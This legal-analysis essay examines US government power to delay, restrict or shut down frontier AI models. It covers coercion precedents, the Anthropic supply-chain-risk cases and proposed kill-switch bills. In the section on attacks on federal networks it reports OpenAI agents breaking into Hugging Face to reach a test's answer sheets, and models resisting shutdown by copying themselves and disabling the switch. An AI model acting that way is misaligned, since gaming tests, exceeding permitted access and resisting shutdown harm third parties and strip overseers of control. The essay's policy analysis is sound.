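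In the late 1950s a Rhode Island commission on young people's morals began sending book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. It had no power to ban a book or punish anyone. But in its letters it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and told them that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books, and the distributor stopped selling them.

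In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the commission. Although the commission's wording was polite and the distributors could in theory refuse, the Court found that their compliance was not voluntary, because people rarely ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same rule to Maria Vullo, a regulator who supervised insurance companies in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that after a school shooting in Florida, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups.

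The justices unanimously held that such conduct, if the NRA could prove it, would violate the First Amendment. A judge has to ask whether someone could reasonably understand what the official said or did, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been considering four factors, which the justices found useful:

- the official's choice of words and tone
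- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official referred to bad consequences for refusing

The NRA had won only the right to continue its lawsuit. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it can be for anyone else to sue. Federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued, but the Court held 6–3 that they had no right to bring the case. The companies had often been removing such posts for their own reasons, so the users could not show that particular officials had caused the removals or would probably cause more. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced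 anyone, though Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought they had coerced Facebook.

### The request to OpenAI

The wording on the public record favours the government. OpenAI called it a request and part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. But the public has not seen what officials wrote or said, and a court would want that evidence first.

The regulatory power factor favours OpenAI. Commerce had just used export law to remove a competitor's models from the market. Its authority to do so was doubtful, but that need not hurt OpenAI's case, because the Rhode Island commission lost even though it had no power to punish anyone. OpenAI also had a Defense Department contract to lose.

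Whether OpenAI felt threatened is less clear. Altman's statement shows that the company was unhappy about the delay, but a company can reluctantly agree to a request it thinks reasonable. There is no public evidence that anyone warned OpenAI what would happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress considers the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every other developer. The government could reply that it had a security reason to ask for more time and that OpenAI also had an interest in preventing misuse of its model.

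On this evidence, a claim of coercion is plausible but unproven. OpenAI was the obvious company to bring one, but it chose to cooperate. A customer could trace the delay to the government more easily than the users in *Murthy* could trace their injuries, because OpenAI had publicly given the request as its reason. But a court could not have stopped the delay once the model was available.

Under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, a customer would also have to show that the request suppressed speech. Someone who wanted GPT-5.6 to write political essays would have a better claim than someone who wanted it to manage a warehouse. The warehouse owner would have to argue that a request nobody can safely refuse is really an order and therefore needs a statute. Justice Puno accepted a similar argument about the Philippine identity system, but an American court would be less likely to accept it.

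### The Pentagon's penalty for refusing

Anthropic had already learned the consequences of refusing the government. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, disputed the company's contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

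On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

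Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3 under two statutes. Both deal with what the government and its contractors buy, and neither was written with AI in mind. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

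The designation did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public, but the company could lose a lot of business because government contractors had to consider whether they could keep using its products. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company feared that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic sued on March 9 in California over the first statute and in Washington over the second. It argued in both courts that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same without the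 speech.

### What the California court decided

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for a decision in the Washington case.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government argued that it had acted because of Anthropic's contract terms, not its speech. She found this hard to believe because the military had accepted usage limits for about two years while praising Claude and giving the company a high-level security clearance. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public, and they announced the penalties the day after Amodei's statement. In its memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

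Lin also saw little sign that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with the company. She also held that the government violated due process by acting before it let Anthropic respond. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers. She noted that the Defense Department may choose whichever AI supplier it wants.

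Her reasoning helps a developer that has publicly resisted a request to delay a model. Relying partly on *Vullo*, she held that a company's statements can be protected speech even when they concern a business negotiation. The developer would still have to prove that officials punished it for what it said, and would need a different argument if they punished it only for releasing the model.

### What the Washington court decided

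The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave more weight to the military's judgment and on April 8 refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court reasoned that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Defense Department reaffirmed the designation on June 3. Anthropic therefore filed a second challenge, which the court combined with the first.

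On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even with good intentions. He found it reasonable for the department to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

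Katsas relied partly on instances in which Claude had refused requests from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had later resolved those problems, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the model after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

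The two courts can disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk without contradicting each other, because one definition of that risk covers "any person" and the other covers only "an adversary". Their conclusions on retaliation are harder to reconcile, because both judges were deciding why the same officials had acted in the same dispute. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Lin reached a different conclusion, though she was considering broader measures, including the ban on all business with military contractors, that were easier to see as punishment.

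Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's warning matters for future requests because the government can now threaten a contractor with a penalty that an appeals court has upheld. The government would still have to connect the penalty to a supply-chain risk. A developer does not make its product less reliable for the military by refusing to delay a public launch, so the government would have a weaker case for designating that developer a supply-chain risk than it had against Anthropic.

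Lin's permanent injunction and the Washington court's decision both stand for now. Military contractors therefore still have to follow the restrictions under the 2018 law, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach "every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

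## Whether unwritten power could reach an advanced AI model

If no statute, specific or general, let the government restrict an AI model, a president who still wanted to restrict one would have to rely on the Constitution alone. His best argument would have four premises:

1. The danger is grave and near.
2. Congress cannot act in time.
3. The order is narrow and brief.
4. Congress has not refused him this power.

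The president would conclude that he may act until Congress can decide. No court has ruled on such an order against an AI developer, so any answer is an inference from cases about ships, steel, oil and newspapers.

### How well the premises hold up

AI developers' warnings help the president show that the danger is grave. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. But a warning about the long run doesn't show that a particular model will hurt anyone soon. The president would need evidence about that model, such as a test in which it broke into the kind of software that runs a power grid. That evidence could fall short of certainty, since nobody can prove a disaster in advance.

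The claim that Congress cannot act in time is true for a few days, but much harder to defend after that. Mark and Scher point out that governments often respond to a new technology only after a catastrophe, as when a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration. They fear that this would be too late for AI. But Congress can act very fast when frightened. On March 6, 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to stop a panic, citing a 1917 wartime statute that was a doubtful basis in peacetime. Congress met on March 9 and approved his action the same day.

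Roosevelt's bank closure is probably the best example of a president halting private business first and getting approval afterwards. But Roosevelt had a statute to cite, and he needed it for only three days. By December 2026 Congress had known about the dangers of frontier models for months, so a president could argue that it was unwilling to act but not that it lacked time.

An order to hold back one model for ten days would be narrow and brief, but the model would be just as capable on the eleventh day, so the same reasoning would support another ten. A president could meet this objection by tying the order to a task with a clear end, such as fixing flaws that the model has found in government software. In the steel case, Justice Frankfurter left open whether a short seizure that would lapse unless Congress approved it might have been lawful. But adding a time limit to an order does not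 give the president the power to issue it.

As of early December 2026, Congress had neither passed nor voted down a bill on stopping AI models, so it had not refused the president this power. That would put him in Jackson's zone of twilight, where he still needs some power of his own. Even if all four premises are true, they show only why such a power would be useful. In the steel case, Justice Clark and the three dissenters thought a grave emergency could give the president that power, while Black and Douglas did not. A court that follows Jackson would ask whether the order falls within something the president already runs, such as the armed forces, federal property or foreign relations. The answer therefore depends at least as much on what he orders as on how dangerous the model is.

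### Delaying a release, withholding weights and halting training

The president would have a weak claim to unwritten power if he ordered a developer to wait 30 days before opening a hosted model to the public. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden such an order, and the president lost in the nearest precedents, the steel case and the Western Union cable case. The developer would lose a month of sales, which the government probably wouldn't have to pay for, and customers who wanted the model for writing could object that the order infringed their speech rights. It would also be hard to show that the order was necessary, because the developer can cut off access to a hosted model if something goes wrong after release.

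An order against publishing a model's weights has a better factual basis, because the release would be irreversible. Congress hasn't addressed this either, and the nearest precedent is the Pentagon Papers case, which applied a heavy presumption against prior restraints. If a court agreed with Mark and Scher that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, the speech objection would fail, but the president would still need authority to give the order.

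This claim is also weak, with one possible exception. If a developer were about to publish weights that would let an untrained person make a pandemic virus, and officials could prove it, a judge might well let them briefly block publication. Justice Brennan's exception for information that would set off a nuclear holocaust offers some support for this.

Halting a training run would be harder still to justify, because nobody outside the company has received anything. Like Truman's order to keep the steel mills running, a president's order to stop a data centre would direct a private business. *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) is an even closer match. Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil field, where producers were pumping so much that prices had collapsed. He used troops to limit how much each well could produce, saying that he was preventing violence. The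 Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the producers who had sued. It held that judges could check whether the facts justified the order, and that there had been no riot or insurrection to justify it.

Stopping a training run would mainly affect the developer's property and its freedom to carry on a business, though researchers might also claim a speech right. Congress has not addressed this case either, and the president's claim to power is the weakest of the five. The best argument for that power is that a model can do damage before its release. This is a good reason to stop a model from interfering with other people's computers, but a much weaker reason to stop training in general.

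### A system that is attacking federal networks

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the agents were after the test's answer sheets. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

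The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't learn until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. FindLaw notes that OpenAI called the attack a "new kind of security incident".

The president's own powers would be strongest if the same agents were inside the Treasury's payment system and the attack were still under way, even if Congress had said nothing. The nearest precedent is *In re Neagle*, and the protective power that Monaghan drew from such cases covers federal operations. Officials could disconnect the Treasury's machines because the government owns them. They could probably also order OpenAI to stop the agents, and cut the agents' connection if the company refused or couldn't. Semafor notes that models have already tried to resist shutdown by copying themselves and disabling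 the switch, so an order to the developer might not be enough.

OpenAI's property and its right to a hearing would be at stake, though the hearing could wait until the attack was over. The president's claim is strong as long as he only stops the attack. If he closed the model to every customer, he would need evidence that their use was also part of the attack. He would seldom need unwritten power, because federal law already makes breaking into computers a crime and makes agencies responsible for securing their own networks.

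The real breach would have given him a weaker claim. Hugging Face is a private company, so the power to protect federal operations would not cover it. The attack had also been over for a week when OpenAI identified its agents and then moved to contain them itself.

### The Prize Cases and private firms

A president who wanted to protect private companies from an attack would have to rely on the broader power to defend the country. In 1787 the delegates drafting the Constitution changed Congress's power to "make war" into a power to "declare war". James Madison, who proposed the change with Elbridge Gerry, said it left the president free to repel sudden attacks.

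Lincoln used this power to blockade Southern ports in April 1861, when Congress was away and the Civil War had just begun. The navy captured several merchant ships, and in the *Prize Cases* (1863) their owners argued that Lincoln could not use war powers before Congress had recognized a war. The Supreme Court upheld the captures five to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president must "resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. But Grier also cited statutes of 1795 and 1807 that let presidents use force against invasion and insurrection, and noted that Congress had later approved what Lincoln did.

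One of the ships, the *Amy Warwick*, was carrying coffee for owners in Richmond, Virginia, so the power did reach American businessmen. The Court treated them as enemies because they lived in territory the Confederacy controlled, whatever their personal loyalties. A California developer that has lost control of its agents is not an enemy in that sense.

The president could still argue that he needed to stop an attack from the developer's data centre. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), the Court upheld damages against an army officer who had taken a trader's goods during the Mexican War. It accepted that officers may take private property in an emergency, but only if the danger is "immediate and impending" or the need is too urgent to wait. A court would probably apply a similar limit to a data centre. It would also want a much more destructive attack than the Hugging Face breach before comparing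 an intrusion to an invasion.

### A foreign military's access

An order to cut off a foreign military's access to a model is closer to the president's own responsibilities than any restriction on American customers. The nearest precedent is *Curtiss-Wright*, though Congress had authorized the arms sales ban in that case. Few Americans would lose anything from the order. A foreign army abroad has no First Amendment rights, and the developer would mainly be defending its freedom to choose its customers.

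The claim to unwritten power would be strong in wartime, because American courts have long treated trade with an enemy as unlawful even without a new statute. But in *Brown v. United States* (1814), the Supreme Court held that even during the War of 1812, officials could not confiscate British-owned timber in Massachusetts unless Congress authorized it.

In peacetime, with Congress silent, the president's claim is plausible but untested. The main objection is that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. His claim would be stronger if he named a particular military and explained what it might do with the model. An order covering every foreign customer would look like an ordinary trade rule.

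### Taking the order to court

Because an order based on unwritten power carries no penalties, a developer could in theory ignore it. The government would then have to send someone to stop the release, as Woodrow Wilson sent destroyers, or prove its case in court to get an injunction. Most developers would probably prefer to sue first, since the government can hurt them in other ways.

A developer that receives such an order clearly has standing, the right to bring a case. A customer has to show that the order caused a real loss and that a ruling would help. A company that runs its business on the model could probably show this, but someone who only hoped to try it might not. Members of Congress usually cannot sue the president for taking over their lawmaking power. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members lacked standing to bring a similar complaint about a law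 on presidential vetoes.

A judge can temporarily block an order within a day or two. The judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether waiting would do it lasting harm, and what the public interest required. A final ruling takes longer, even in an expedited case. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government first sued, and the steel case 55 days after Truman's order.

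Courts give security claims great weight at that stage. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups seeking to protect whales had won limits on the navy's use of sonar in training. The Supreme Court removed those limits, relying largely on what senior officers said the training required. Grier had gone further in the *Prize Cases*, writing that courts must accept the president's decision to treat the rebellion as a war.

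Judges defer much less on whether the president has the power he claims, as Truman found. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court ruled that an American held by the military as an enemy fighter must have a fair chance to dispute the facts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war is "not a blank check for the President". A court would probably believe specific, sworn evidence that a model is dangerous, and the judge might read some of it in private. But the court would still ask where the power to stop the model comes from.

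A short order may end before any court answers that question. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit ended before a judge could rule. Londoño's complaint that there is "no mechanism or recourse" for others to question such White House decisions goes too far, because Legion LegalTech was able to sue. Supreme Court cases have also ended before a ruling. In 2017 the Court agreed to review President Trump's 90-day ban on entry from six countries, but the ban expired before argument, and the justices dropped the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute.

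Courts can still rule on a dispute that has ended if disputes of that kind are always too short to litigate fully and the same party is likely to face another. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Court used this exception to rule on a judge's order against reporting parts of a murder case, although the order had expired. A developer that releases several models a year could make the same argument. But even if the court accepted it, the ruling would come long after the order had taken effect. In practice, the most important decision would be the first, which a judge has to make within days on incomplete evidence.

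### The bills in Congress

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would replace these uncertain claims with a statute. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that they came two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give them to the homeland security secretary.

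A third bill, the American AI Security Act, would make every developer of a covered model wait before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10.

| Bill | What triggers a restriction | Duration | Review | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable after a new finding | A hearing in the department. A federal court in Washington can review a final order. | In House committees, with Trahan revising it |
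| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No limit | The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit. | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | The planned release of any covered model | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. | In House committees |

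A 2025 Senate bill would go further. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than a set amount of computation unless they complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme. The programme would end after seven years if Congress did not renew it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before harm occurs, and it covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It could therefore authorize a delayed launch, a ban on publishing weights or a halt to training if the risk met the bill's definition. The risk must come from help with weapons, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without real human oversight, or from a model that escapes control. The bill excludes information that the public can already get, unless the only source is another general-purpose AI model. This rule would have weakened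 Anthropic's defence in June that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The AI Kill Switch Act could not delay a first release, because it requires an incident and covers only systems that a company already offers to others. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Even if that argument succeeded, the bill might still not apply, because OpenAI had not yet offered the model to anyone.

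Both bills make it hard for a developer to get quick relief. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. The secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge examining the evidence, though the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could go to court at once, but if it lost, its model could stay off indefinitely. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

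The Center for American Progress also wants a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the president. An override would be difficult to write because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress generally has to pass a new law to undo an executive act, and the president can veto that law. Congress could avoid this problem by making each order expire unless Congress votes to extend it.

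Any bill that doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Some Republicans also want legislation. Brett Guthrie, a senior House Republican, supports requiring a kill switch and hoped to pass a bill before the session ended, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, Associated Press reports, and the Democrats alone are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

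### How a vote would change the answer

Passing the FRONTIER Act would strengthen some presidential orders and make others much harder to defend. An order that followed the bill's procedure would fall in Jackson's authorization category, so the developer would have to challenge the evidence or rely on its constitutional rights.

The bill would also forbid other routes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls the bill the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text names the president and covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on that ground. A president who used an unwritten power or an older statute to do so would be acting against the will of Congress. The wording might even cover a request like the one officials made to OpenAI over GPT-5.6,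 if such a risk was the reason for it.

The clause has two gaps. A president could say he was acting for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign intelligence service. He could also argue that Congress cannot stop him from repelling an attack. In 1978 Congress made a surveillance statute the exclusive means of wiretapping for foreign intelligence, and the administration of George W. Bush later claimed that the president could bypass it in wartime. The Supreme Court never settled that dispute. A president would have a fairly good chance of winning the second argument if he were cutting off agents that were attacking the Treasury, but not if he were delaying a product launch.

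The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause. If Congress passed it alone, the government would have clear authority after an incident, but a developer could argue that Congress had considered shutdowns and chosen to allow them only then. As with Truman and the Taft-Hartley Act, that would be a good argument against an order delaying a first release, unless the law expressly preserved the government's other powers.

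If the bills expire in committee, the president's position will hardly change. A floor vote against giving the government a shutdown power would weaken his position much more, because a developer could compare it to the House's 1947 vote against seizure power. If Congress passed a bill and the president vetoed it, the law would stay the same, but his lawyers would have to explain why he could use a power without limits after vetoing a bill that granted it with limits attached.
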